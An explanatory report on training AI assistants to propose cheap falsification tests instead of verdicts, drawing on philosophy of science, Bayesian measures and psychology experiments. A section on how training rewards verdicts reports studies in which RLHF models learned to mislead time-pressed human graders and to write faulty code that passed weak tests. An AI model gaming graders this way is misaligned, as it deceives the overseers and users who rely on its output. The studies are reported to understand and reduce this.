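# Training AI assistants to propose cheap falsification tests instead of verdicts

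## What does it mean to propose a test instead of a verdict?

When someone asks an AI assistant whether a claim is true, the assistant can state a conclusion or propose a quick check that could show that the claim is wrong. The difference matters to users, who often ask about things they cannot judge for themselves, and to the people who train and supervise these systems, who have to grade many answers they have no time to verify. Scientists and engineers have long proposed such checks, and AI researchers have begun to study whether the language models behind these assistants can learn to do the same.

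### A slow web page

Suppose a developer asks why a web page takes so long to load. One assistant answers that the cause is the database query, the request that fetches the page's contents. Another suggests switching the query off for a minute, and adds that if the page stays slow, the query is not the cause. Both assistants may suspect the same thing, but the second gives the developer a way to find out if the suspicion is wrong, rather than just a conclusion to believe or doubt.

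A verdict is an assistant's conclusion that a claim is true or false, or that an option is best. A falsification test is a check with an outcome, named in advance, that would count against the claim. General advice names no such outcome, so a developer told only to "look into the query" can read almost any result as support for a suspicion about the query.

Suppose the page becomes fast once the query is off. The claim has survived, but switching off the query also empties the page, so the browser has less to draw. The page would speed up whether the query or the drawing was slow, so this test can't tell which is at fault. A discriminating test is one whose likely results differ between the rival explanations. Here the developer could feed the page a saved copy of the query's results, so that the browser draws everything it usually does without waiting for the database. If the query is at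 fault, the page speeds up, and if the drawing is at fault, it stays slow.

People other than the developer may also have to judge the answer. The company that built the assistant may pay a contractor to grade it, and a manager may have to approve a repair that the assistant has written. Both are overseers, meaning people or weaker models that must judge an AI system's output for training, evaluation or approval. Overseers and users can need different things. The contractor probably can't access the slow page, and so may be unable to run a test that takes the developer one minute.

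Engineers will find proposing a test familiar. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter in the company's book on running large computer services, describes fault-finding as a loop in which engineers guess at possible causes and try to test each guess. It adds that newcomers are typically held back by their limited knowledge of the system. An assistant that suggests which test to run could supply some of that knowledge and still leave the developer to judge the result.

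### Where the idea comes from

In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the American geologist Chamberlin described how investigators grow attached to their own explanations. A hasty explanation becomes a tentative theory, then an adopted one, and finally a "ruling theory". Along the way, the investigator unknowingly dwells on facts that fit the theory and neglects those that don't. Chamberlin's remedy was to develop every reasonable explanation at once, so that none becomes a favorite.

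The method's second advantage is that it helps when several causes act together. Chamberlin's example was the basins of the Great Lakes, which were shaped partly by old river valleys, glaciers and the sagging of the earth's crust. Similarly, if the query and the drawing each cause half of a web page's delay, a developer with only the query in mind will speed it up, see some improvement and stop looking.

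In a 1934 book, the philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it. He used this asymmetry to separate scientific claims from others, arguing that a claim is scientific only if some possible observation could contradict it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* treats the problem of separating the two, known as the problem of demarcation, as a main concern of his early work.

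Everyday claims are rarely as easy to disprove as the one about swans. If the page stays slow, that rules out the query as the cause only if the switch worked and no other slow step was running at the same time, since a page waiting for two slow steps at once may be just as slow after one is removed. A falsification test therefore has an outcome that would *count against* a claim, which is weaker than disproving it.

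Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, combined the two ideas into a routine. The scientist devises alternative hypotheses, designs an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude one or more of them, runs it carefully enough to get a clear result, and then repeats the cycle with whatever remains. Platt, a biophysicist, also recommended a question to ask of any theory: "But sir, what experiment could disprove your hypothesis?" Some of the experiments Platt admired were very quick. Over supper, three physicists thought of a way to test mirror symmetry in particle reactions. They had rearranged their apparatus by midnight and saw the answer by four in the morning.

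Platt believed that this routine explained why molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing faster than other fields. His evidence was a collection of successes, and he did not compare them with the results of similar scientists who worked differently. *Strong Inference: Rationale or Inspiration?*, a later appraisal, notes that Platt's article gained a following in fields from ecology to psychology, but also drew severe criticism for idealizing certain fields and for its treatment of history and philosophy. Strong inference is better taken as a sensible method than as a proven cause of fast progress.

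The recipe is also limited because an experiment can only separate explanations that someone has thought of. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026) showed this by giving two AI models 12 rounds of simulated measurements to discover an equation. The true curve had a narrow peak that the starting data missed. GPT-6.1-Sol measured mostly where its leading equations disagreed. It measured inside the peak in only one of 32 trials and never recovered the curve. Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed the disagreements less closely, reached the peak in 19 trials and recovered the curve in seven. Random measurements would have reached the peak in 82% of trials.

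The same thing can happen with the slow page. Suppose an advertising script that nobody has considered is slowing it down. A developer who goes straight to the saved copy will see the page stay slow and wrongly conclude that the drawing is the cause. The cruder test of switching the query off leads to a correct conclusion here, because the page stays slow and the developer learns only that the query is not the cause.

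Machines chose experiments this way well before the current assistants. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robotic system for studying yeast genes. Adam stored competing hypotheses in logical form, selected experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments and revised the probability of each hypothesis.

Research on language models has since taken up parts of the problem. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) is a benchmark that requires a model to state a hypothesis, the smallest experiment that could distinguish it from alternatives, and the result that would reject it. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) examines confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes, by having models work out which objects turn on a device. The proposal to train assistants to offer tests draws on several sources rather than a single founding paper: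 this work, experiments with people who receive AI advice, and schemes for supervising systems with more knowledge than their supervisors.

### How training rewards the verdict

An assistant starts as a model that has learned to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the stages that follow. First, the model learns to respond to questions by imitating example answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, it produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. For many tasks, the scores come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, the program supplies the score.

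Whether an assistant tends to give verdicts or propose tests therefore depends on the examples it imitates and on what its graders reward. A grader comparing the two answers about the slow page cannot check whether the query is at fault, but can see that one answer settles the question and the other requires work from the developer.

Several studies suggest that graders in this position favor confidence. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that people preferred more assertive outputs, and that assertiveness distorted how they marked errors. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias in the five reward models it tested. All five preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to one that began by admitting doubt. When the correct answer began with the admission, their accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. The bias is not fixed,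 since the researchers reduced it by removing the part of a reward model's internal activity that tracked hedging.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a language model used to grade other models' outputs can give high scores to responses that merely assert their own correctness. In one batch of 4,096 responses, a keyword search flagged 3,082 for regrading because they contained phrases asserting correctness.

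Training against such graders can make an assistant more convincing without making it more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After reinforcement learning, human approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. On the reading task, with one of the two reward models, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The models were small and are now old, but the graders struggled because they lacked time, and better models do not fix that.

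Tests alone may not solve the problem, because an assistant rewarded for passing weak tests may learn only to pass weak tests. In the programming half of that experiment, the model was rewarded during training for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. The judges could write and run their own tests, but the model learned to produce faulty programs that passed them.

These studies compare confident verdicts with hedged or less convincing verdicts, not with proposed tests. A proposed test can sound confident, as in "switch it off, and if the page stays slow, I was wrong." The research on hedging doesn't show whether graders would mark down such a response.

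Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, come closer to the comparison. They trained models to say whether a short program was correct or buggy. They gave a fixed reward, *b*, for the answer "correct", without checking it. They gave a reward of *r* for "buggy" only if the model also supplied an input that made the program fail, which a computer could confirm. When the program is buggy, a model that bluffs by answering "correct" always gets *b*. A model that honestly tries to supply a failing input gets *r* only if the input works. If that happens with probability *p*, its average reward is *pr*, so to a first approximation, training favors honesty when *pr* is greater than *b*.

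Before this training, one of the two coding models found a working input 73.5% of the time. For that model, the reward for the checkable answer would have to be about 1.36 times the reward for the bluff to break even. Setting the reward too high also causes errors: when *pr* was three times *b*, both coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy. The failing input in this experiment is a test that the model has already found and a computer has confirmed, not just a suggestion for a user to try. The result is still relevant to the proposal because it shows how rewarding an unchecked verdict can displace an answer that someone could check.

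### What each answer asks of the user

A developer who receives a verdict has to decide whether to believe it, and can tell little from its wording. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge. The wording scored 0.56 on a measure of how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. The questions were factual rather than diagnostic, but a developer who reads "it is the database query" faces the same difficulty.

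With the test, the developer does not need to trust the assistant's judgment about the cause. The loading time is the same whoever suggested measuring it, and if the guess is wrong, the developer finds out within a minute instead of after a week spent rewriting the query. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) argues more generally that users should be able to decide whether to accept a claim through checks they have the time and means to run, without seeing inside the model. It also requires each check to have a known chance of exposing a conflict if there is one, however the model answers. Few everyday tests meet that requirement, and an assistant that picks the test can pick a weak one.

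The main objection is that tests move work from the assistant to the user. On a live shopping site, switching off the query may leave customers with an empty page. A developer who is new to the code may not know where the switch is, and one without the right permissions cannot use it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* similarly notes that a check that takes an algorithm little computation can be hard for a person. If the assistant is nearly always right about slow pages, the developer also has to run the test every time to catch a rare mistake.

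Some questions need an answer before a test can be run, and others have no quick test. If a website is failing and customers are leaving, trying the most likely fix may be better than finding out exactly what went wrong. A company choosing a database for the next five years can't test five years of use before it decides. Chamberlin accepted a version of this objection in 1890, warning that in practical affairs a prompt decision with some error is often better than a precise one that takes longer.

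An assistant can also give both a verdict and a test, by saying that the query is the likely cause and that switching it off for a minute would show if that is wrong. The developer can then act on the verdict in an emergency and run the test otherwise. The risk is that a developer who has already read the likely cause will see no reason to run the test.

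## How is the value of a test measured?

An assistant can propose poor tests, so users and graders need a way to tell good tests from bad ones. Statisticians and philosophers worked out most of the measures long before language models existed. Their work compares tests with one another but doesn't show whether people do better with a test than with a verdict, although the same calculations can be used to value a verdict too.

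In this version of the slow web page example, there are two possible causes: the database query and a set of large images in the page's fixed layout, which load whether or not the query runs. Before testing, the developer gives the query a probability of 0.6 and the images 0.4. All numbers in this example are invented.

### Likelihood ratios

The developer could switch the query off. If the query is the cause, the page becomes fast with probability 0.95 rather than 1, since another slow step might occasionally hide the improvement. If the images are the cause, the page becomes fast with probability 0.10, perhaps because traffic dropped at the same time.

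Alternatively, the developer could search the database's log for slow queries. The probability of finding some is 0.9 if the query is the cause, and still 0.7 if the images are, because a busy database nearly always logs a few.

A likelihood ratio is how probable a result is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(result, if the claim is true) ÷ P(result, if the claim is false)

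By Bayes' theorem, the odds on the claim after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. The odds on the query start at 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. If the page becomes fast with the query off, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 9.5, so the odds rise to 14.25 and the probability to 0.93. If the page stays slow, the ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.90, or 1/18, and the probability falls to 0.08.

The log search changes the developer's estimate much less. Finding slow queries has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.7 = 1.29, which raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.66. The log would probably have looked the same if the images were to blame, though the developer may feel that it has confirmed the suspicion.

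### Expected information gain

A likelihood ratio applies to a particular result, but the developer has to choose a test before seeing its result. Suppose a certain timeout message appears in 5% of cases where the query is the cause and never otherwise. Finding the message would prove that the query is the cause, but the developer probably won't find it.

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a way to value the whole experiment in advance. He built on Claude Shannon's theory of communication, and had in mind experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. Expected information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty, in bits, that a test is expected to bring. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. For two suspects, one with probability *p*, the uncertainty is

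H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

and the expected information gain is the uncertainty before the test minus the average uncertainty after it, with each result weighted by how probable it is. The developer starts with H(0.6) = 0.971 bits. The table works through both tests, using unrounded figures at each step.

| Step | Switching off the query | Searching the log |
|---|---|---|
| Result that favors the query | Page becomes fast | Slow queries found |
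| Probability of that result | 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61 | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82 |
| Query's probability after it | 0.57 ÷ 0.61 = 0.934 | 0.54 ÷ 0.82 = 0.659 |
| Uncertainty after it | 0.349 bits | 0.926 bits |
| Probability of the opposite result | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Query's probability after the opposite result | 0.03 ÷ 0.39 = 0.077 | 0.06 ÷ 0.18 = 0.333 |
| Uncertainty after the opposite result | 0.391 bits | 0.918 bits |
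| Average uncertainty after the test | 0.366 bits | 0.925 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.971 − 0.366 = 0.605 bits | 0.971 − 0.925 = 0.046 bits |

Searching the log for the timeout message is worth only 0.02 bits, even though finding it would be conclusive. Switching off the query is worth about 13 times as much.

The two measures are closely related. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, argues that, costs aside, measuring an experiment's information amounts to measuring how much its likelihood ratios vary. If every possible result has a ratio of 1, no one can learn anything from the experiment. The log search comes close to that, with ratios of 1.29 and 0.33, while the switch has ratios of 9.5 and 0.056.

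The same calculation applies to a verdict. If an assistant names the right suspect 90% of the time, whichever suspect that is, its verdict is worth 0.51 bits to the developer, a little less than switching off the query. If it is right only 60% of the time, its verdict is worth 0.03 bits, less than the log search. But the developer may not know how accurate the assistant is. Someone who understands the page can estimate what switching off the query would do, but estimating the assistant's accuracy takes a track record, and Sadi and colleagues found that the assistant's wording is a poor guide to it.

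Tests also take time. The switch yields 0.605 bits a minute if it takes one minute, and a 30-second log search yields 0.092 bits a minute. If the developer has to wait 20 minutes for permission to use the switch, its yield drops to 0.03 bits a minute and the log search is the better first test. The two tests have equal yields per minute when the switch takes about six and a half minutes.

Dividing a test's information by the effort it takes gives only a rough ranking. The developer can't collect 0.6 bits by searching the same log 13 times, because the later searches would repeat the first. Even an easy, informative test is worth running only if its result might change what the developer does.

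### What the calculation leaves out

Expected information gain depends on which hypotheses are on the list. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to combine the calculation with a way of adding hypotheses. A language model proposes equations that might describe a process, a numerical program fits them to the data, and the system runs the experiment with the highest expected information gain. The language model then proposes new equations based on where the current ones fit badly. On four sets of simulated science problems, the system made more accurate final predictions than the rival methods, including one that chose experiments on which its hypotheses disagreed. The methods differed in other ways too, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of the calculation.

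Yuh and colleagues also split the gain into information about which equation is right and information about the numbers in it. In the slow page example, timing the query to the millisecond may reveal a lot about the query but very little about whether the query, rather than the images, is slowing the page. A developer who wants to find the cause should count only the information that helps distinguish between the possible causes. For predicting new results, though, Yuh and colleagues found that counting both kinds of information worked better than counting either alone.

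Sometimes no test of the available kind can distinguish between the competing explanations. *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) describes a program that detects this before an AI agent wastes its experiments. In one example, which models how a drug moves through the body, some of the model's constants can't be told apart no matter how many oral doses the researcher tries. The program recommends adding an injected dose, as pharmacologists already do.

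One benchmark asks AI models to work out the physics of simulated worlds. In two worlds, the top grade for explanation required a distinction that models could not make with any of the permitted experiments. All 15 models that predicted the motion accurately in those worlds failed the explanation grade, compared with five of nine in worlds where the experiments allowed the distinction. An assistant in that position should say that the available tests cannot settle the question, and graders should not mark it down for doing so.

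### When a positive test can refute

A positive test tries a case that should fit if the current hypothesis is true, and a negative test tries a case that should not. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that a positive test can refute a hypothesis and is often more likely to do so than a negative test. Psychologists had often made the mistake of equating negative tests with attempts to refute, after experiments in which people trying to guess a rule about numbers mostly proposed examples that fitted their guess.

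They compare the set of cases that the hypothesis picks out with the set of cases that really have the property. In one of their examples, a manufacturer believes that television commercials are the way to advertise its products. Running a television commercial is a positive test, and trying any other kind of advertising is a negative test. The table covers all five ways the two sets can relate. The examples in its last two rows are this report's own.

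| What really works | How the hypothesis relates to the truth | Can a positive test refute it? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any visual advertising | Too narrow | No | Yes, if a magazine advertisement works |
| Prime-time television only | Too broad | Yes, if a daytime commercial fails | No |
| Humorous advertising | Partly overlapping | Yes, if a serious commercial fails | Yes, if a funny radio advertisement works |
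| Radio only | No overlap | Yes, every time | Yes, if a radio advertisement works |
| Television commercials | Exactly right | No | No |

Only a negative test helps when the hypothesis is too narrow. If the manufacturer tests only television commercials, every one succeeds, so it gains confidence and never discovers that magazines would have worked as well. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, built a set of guessing games for language models around this situation. They compare it to the history of physics, where Newtonian mechanics turned out to be a special case of a broader theory.

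People rarely know which row of the table they are in. Klayman and Ha showed that someone who knows roughly how common the property is can still work out which kind of test is more likely to refute the hypothesis. Suppose 100 of a website's 1,000 pages are slow, and a developer suspects that the slow pages are the ones with a search box. There are also 100 pages with a search box, but only 70 of them are slow, so the other 30 slow pages don't have one.

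Checking a random page with a search box exposes the error 30 times in 100, compared with 30 times in 900, or about 3% of the time, for a page without one. The positive test is therefore nine times as likely to refute the hypothesis. More generally, if the hypothesis picks out about as many cases as actually have the property, and a proportion *p* of all cases have it, the positive test is (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* times as likely to refute. The advantage disappears when half of all cases have the property, and reverses above that.

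The choice also depends on which mistake matters more. An employer who worries about hiring incompetent people should examine the applicants judged competent, which is a positive test. A health service that worries about missing an infectious disease should recheck people who tested negative for it.

Klayman and Ha also discuss experiments in which people had to find out whether someone was an extrovert. Many chose to ask what the person would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts answer that question in much the same way, so the likelihood ratio of any answer is close to 1. "Are you shy?" would separate them better. A test proposed by an assistant, whether positive or negative, should likewise be likely to give different results depending on whether the hypothesis is true.

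When test results are unreliable, a refutation is no longer final and a pass also counts as evidence. Klayman and Ha calculated that, before the test, passing and failing contribute equally to the expected size of the change in belief. For example, if the test is to switch off the query, a fast page has probability 0.61 and would raise the probability that the query is the cause by 0.334. A slow page has probability 0.39 and would lower it by 0.523. Multiplying each result's probability by the change it would produce gives 0.204 in both cases, because the less likely result has the larger effect.

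### Severe tests

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) starts from how hard a test is to pass. She sets two conditions for treating data as evidence for a claim. The data must agree with the claim, and the claim must have been very likely to do worse on the test if false. When both conditions hold, the claim has passed a severe test.

The second condition concerns the false-pass rate, the probability that a false claim passes a given test. If the images are the real cause, the claim that the query is the cause still passes the switch test 10% of the time. It passes the log search 70% of the time, so passing that search is poor evidence for the claim.

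Severity depends on the exact claim as well as on the test. In Mayo's example, someone takes 100 measurements of a body of water to find out whether its average temperature is above 150 degrees Fahrenheit. The measurements average 152, with a standard error of one degree. If the true temperature were 150, the average would have been below 152 about 98% of the time, so the claim that the water is above 150 has passed a severe test. The figure drops to 84% for the claim that it is above 151, and to 16% for above 153. An assistant should therefore report exactly which claim passed, not just that "the test passed."

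Mayo also objects to relying on likelihood ratios alone, since they compare a claim only with a chosen rival. For example, finding one white swan rules out the theory that all swans are black, so the claim that 90% of swans are white has an infinite likelihood ratio over that theory. But nobody has tested the 90% claim against the possibility that 30% are white.

The slow-page test has the same weakness, because switching off the query also gives the browser less to draw. Suppose the developer adds slow drawing as a third suspect with a probability of 0.2, and scales the query down to 0.48 and the images to 0.32. If drawing is to blame, switching off the query makes the page fast with probability 0.9. After a fast result, the probability that the query is to blame is 68%, compared with 93% when there were two suspects, and the probability for drawing is 27%. The test is therefore a severe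 test of the images, but a very weak one of the drawing.

Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers hold that a test's severity matters but does not change the likelihood ratio. Mayo replies that this ignores how the researcher arrived at the result. If a drug trial fails and the researcher then searches the data until some group of patients appears to benefit, the likelihood ratio for that group can be large even if the drug does nothing.

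A user or overseer who sees only the results an assistant chooses to report needs to know how many tests it tried, whichever side is right about likelihood ratios in general. If a false claim has a 10% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has a 65% chance of passing at least one, and the assistant might report only that pass.

### When the fault lies with the test

A slow page counts against the query only if the switch worked, and every test relies on assumptions of this kind. This is the Duhem-Quine problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that we cannot test a hypothesis in isolation. If a hypothesis H and auxiliary assumptions A together imply a result that does not occur, at least one of them is false, but logic alone cannot show which.

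In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a prediction failed because of the theory or because of another assumption. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. They kept the theory, gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, some astronomers tried the same repair and searched for another planet near the sun. No such planet existed, and the error was in Newton's theory.

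Even the result of an experiment can depend on auxiliary assumptions. *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, from the same encyclopedia, gives the example of an experiment on whether light travels faster in air or in water. The experimenter saw a greenish spot to the right of a whitish one. Without further assumptions about the apparatus, the spots showed nothing about the speed of light.

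The usual reply is that controls narrow down the possible explanations, and the slow-page example shows how much they help. The earlier figures assumed that the switch worked. Suppose it silently fails 30% of the time, leaving the page slow. If the query is the cause, the page stays slow with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335. If the images are the cause, it stays slow with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.93. The likelihood ratio of a slow page is then 0.36 instead of 0.056, and the probability that the query is the cause falls to 35% instead of 8%.

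The developer can recover most of the lost value by checking that the database received no requests while the switch was off. This takes a few seconds and removes the need for the assumption most likely to be wrong. A good proposal from an assistant would include the check: "Switch the query off, confirm that the database is idle, and then time the page."

Mayo's book *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) gives an everyday example of how such checks can make a conclusion more reliable than any one of the instruments behind it. Mayo weighs herself on three scales before and after a trip, and all three show a gain of at least four pounds. To check the scales, she holds three one-pound books, and every scale correctly registers the extra weight. It would be a strange coincidence if the scales were accurate for the books but all wrong about her own weight.

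Controls replace a doubtful assumption with a safer one. They do not solve the logical problem, since each relies on assumptions of its own. The developer trusts the database's count of requests, just as Mayo trusts the weight of the books. Physicists went through a longer version of this process after the 1919 eclipse, when measurements of starlight bending around the sun favored Einstein's theory over Newton's. Mayo recounts that defenders of Newton proposed other causes for the bending, which researchers had to test and reject one at a time.

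### Combining several results

Likelihood ratios from separate tests multiply if the tests are independent once we know which suspect is to blame. Suppose the page stays slow with the query off (a ratio of 1/18) and the log contains no slow queries (a ratio of 1/3). The combined ratio is 1/54, which lowers the odds that the query is to blame from 1.5 to 0.028, a probability of about 3%. If the log does contain slow queries, the combined ratio is 1/18 × 1.29, or about 1/14, and the probability is about 10%, slightly above the 8% that the stronger test gives alone.

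Multiplying ratios overstates the evidence when the tests repeat each other. A developer who searched the same log ten times and multiplied ten ratios of 1.29 would get about 12, more than the 9.5 from a successful switch test, but would learn nothing after the first search. An assistant that proposes five tests can make the same mistake if all five depend on the same log.

Stopping early also raises the risk of rejecting a true hypothesis. An ordinary significance test limits this risk, usually to 5%, but only if the researcher decides in advance how much data to collect. Mayo cites the well-known result that someone who keeps collecting data and checking for significance will eventually reject a true hypothesis with probability 1. People troubleshooting a web page work the same way, running tests until they feel sure.

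E-values measure evidence in a way that allows for this. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. We can picture it as the money a skeptic has after starting with $1 and betting against the hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, the skeptic cannot expect to make money, so a large gain is evidence against the hypothesis.

A likelihood ratio inverted to measure evidence against the query has this property. If the page stays slow with the query off, the skeptic's money is multiplied by 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18. If the page becomes fast, the money is multiplied by 0.10 ÷ 0.95 = 0.105. When the query is to blame, these outcomes have probabilities 0.05 and 0.95, so the average factor is 0.05 × 18 + 0.95 × 0.105 = 1.

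The skeptic can bet the winnings from one test on the next, so the e-values multiply. In 1939, Jean Ville proved that if the bets are fair, the chance of *ever* reaching $20 from $1 is at most 1 in 20. A developer who clears the query only when the product reaches 20 will therefore clear a query that is at fault at most 5% of the time, however many tests there are and whenever the testing stops. One slow page gives 18, which is just short of the threshold, but a slow page and a clean log together give 54, which is enough to clear the query.

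The guarantee holds only if the skeptic sets the terms of each bet before seeing the result and the probabilities behind the odds are right for the hypothesis under test. Earlier results can influence which test comes next. Mayo notes that a similar limit on misleading likelihood ratios holds for two precise hypotheses chosen in advance, but fails when researchers choose the rival to suit the data. Naming the outcome in advance, which the definition of a falsification test already requires, therefore also allows the developer to stop at any time.

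A researcher who wants to be free to stop at any time needs stronger evidence than one who fixes the number of measurements in advance. In the water example, an average of 152 is significant at about the 2% level if the researcher planned on exactly 100 measurements. But even the best-fitting rival hypothesis, a true temperature of 152, has a likelihood ratio of only 7.4 against a temperature of 150. That is well short of 20, so a researcher without a fixed plan would have to keep measuring.

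## Does teaching people to test their ideas improve their conclusions?

A proposed test helps only if the person runs it, reads the result correctly and gives up the idea when the result contradicts it. Researchers have studied for decades whether people do this unprompted and whether teaching helps. Teaching could improve the tests people design, the accuracy of their conclusions, or both. The main studies do not compare a proposed test with a verdict from an adviser, though some of their results are relevant to that comparison.

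### The 2-4-6 task

In the best-known experiment, Wason (1960, *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*) told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for choosing each, and heard whether each set fitted. They were supposed to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, the experimenter told them so and they carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

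The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Nearly all the wrong guesses were narrower than that, and the most common first guess was numbers that go up in twos. A student with that guess who tries 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24 will hear "yes" every time. Hearing "no" may not help either. The set 6, 4, 2 breaks both the rule and the guess, so a "no" is consistent with the guess. Klayman and Ha showed that when the guess is narrower than the rule, only a negative test can expose the error. Here, that means trying a set that breaks the guess, such as 1, 17, 23, and hearing "yes".

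*Failing to Falsify* reports that 21 of 29 students eventually found the rule. Six were right at their first announcement. Thirteen made one wrong announcement, and ten of those were right at the next attempt. Nine made two or more wrong announcements, and one never announced a rule.

Wason also measured how the students tested their ideas. He compared each written reason with the set it accompanied and with every later set, and counted how many sets broke the pattern in the reason and how many fitted it. The six students who were right first time averaged 1.79 sets that broke the pattern for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong.

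This is a correlation, since Wason did not teach anyone to test differently. The successful students also tried more sets before announcing a rule, eight on average compared with 3.7, so they may have been more patient. The ratio also compares old reasons with later sets, so students could raise it by switching to a new idea without ever trying to refute the first.

Fifteen of the 21 students who found the rule did so only after hearing that an earlier answer was wrong. A verdict from someone who knew the answer helped them, and Wason pointed out that no such authority exists in real life. Some students clung to their ideas even after being told they were wrong. In more than half of cases, the next set of numbers they tried still fitted the rejected rule. One student announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. When told this was wrong, she tried three more sets and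 announced that adding the gap between the first two numbers to the second number gives the third. This is the same rule in different words, and Wason compared the rewording to blaming a failed spell on its pronunciation.

After a bad test result, a user can reword the idea and carry on believing it. An assistant that proposes a test could guard against this by stating exactly which idea a bad result would count against.

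### Looking for two rules, or for opposites

Psychologists later developed instructions to help people with this kind of task. *Failing to Falsify* tried two of them on language models and describes both as well established in people.

Under the Dual-Goal instruction, people look for two rules instead of one. DAX is the original hidden rule, and MED covers every set that DAX does not. The experimenter answers "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". The set 6, 4, 2 is therefore an example of MED rather than a failed attempt at DAX, which gives people a reason to look for more sets like it.

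Suppose someone believes that DAX means "numbers that go up in twos" and MED means everything else. To check the guess about MED, they might try 1, 17, 23. The answer is "DAX", which refutes both guesses. A positive test of one rule is a negative test of the other, so people can make the negative test they need while still looking for examples that fit.

Under the other instruction, thinking in opposites, people pick one property of the last set and build a new set with the opposite property. Starting from 8, 10, 12, someone could replace even numbers with odd ones and try 7, 9, 11. That set still goes up in twos, so it would not expose the common wrong guess. Replacing equal gaps with unequal ones might give 8, 10, 35, which would expose it. The instruction makes people vary their tests, but they still have to find a property that matters.

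Both instructions change which tests people choose. The rule people announce is then scored, so the task can show whether better tests lead to more accurate conclusions. The setting is unusually favorable, though, because the feedback is always correct and one contrary answer is enough to refute a guess. A developer investigating a slow web page has to allow for the possibility that a contrary result might come from a faulty switch or a sudden drop in traffic.

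### Changing one thing at a time

School science lessons teach the control-of-variables strategy, which is closer to designing a discriminating test. Students find out whether something matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that respect. To learn whether a spring's length affects how far it stretches, a child should compare a long spring and a short one with the same width and wire, and hang the same weight from each. If the wire differs too, either difference could explain the result.

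Chen and Klahr (1999), in *All Other Things Being Equal*, taught this strategy to children aged seven to ten. The 87 children in the study worked with springs, balls rolling down ramps, and objects sinking in water. Before any teaching, 26% of the second graders' comparisons were sound, compared with 34% for third graders and 48% for fourth graders. Choosing at random would have produced about 8%.

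One group received a short lesson in which the experimenter showed them good and bad comparisons, asked them to judge each one, and then explained why it could or could not answer the question. The experimenter also asked these children to explain their own comparisons and say whether they could "tell for sure" from the result. A second group answered the same questions about their own comparisons without the lesson, and a third group had neither. The children who had the lesson learned to design sound comparisons, but the questions alone did not help. An assistant that only asks "How could you test that?" may likewise be of little use to someone who doesn't know what a good test looks like.

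Chen and Klahr checked whether the children could use the strategy elsewhere. The children investigated a new feature of the same equipment on the same day, and the other two sets of equipment about a week later. Seven months later, teachers at one of the two schools handed out a booklet of 15 comparisons about subjects such as growing plants and baking cookies, and children marked each as a good or bad test. Children who had learned the strategy could use it with new equipment, and older children were better at applying it to the booklet. The booklet results are weaker evidence because they compare 24 children from the original study with 31 classmates who had not taken part. The original children were volunteers, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

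At the other school, Chen and Klahr also tested the children's conclusions by asking them, before and after their experiments, what effect each feature had. They found that the lesson improved both the children's experiments and their understanding of the springs, ramps and sinking objects. Their explanation is that sound comparisons gave the children informative results, whereas muddled ones could mislead them. Better tests led to more accurate beliefs in this setting, where a child could run a test in minutes and see a clear result.

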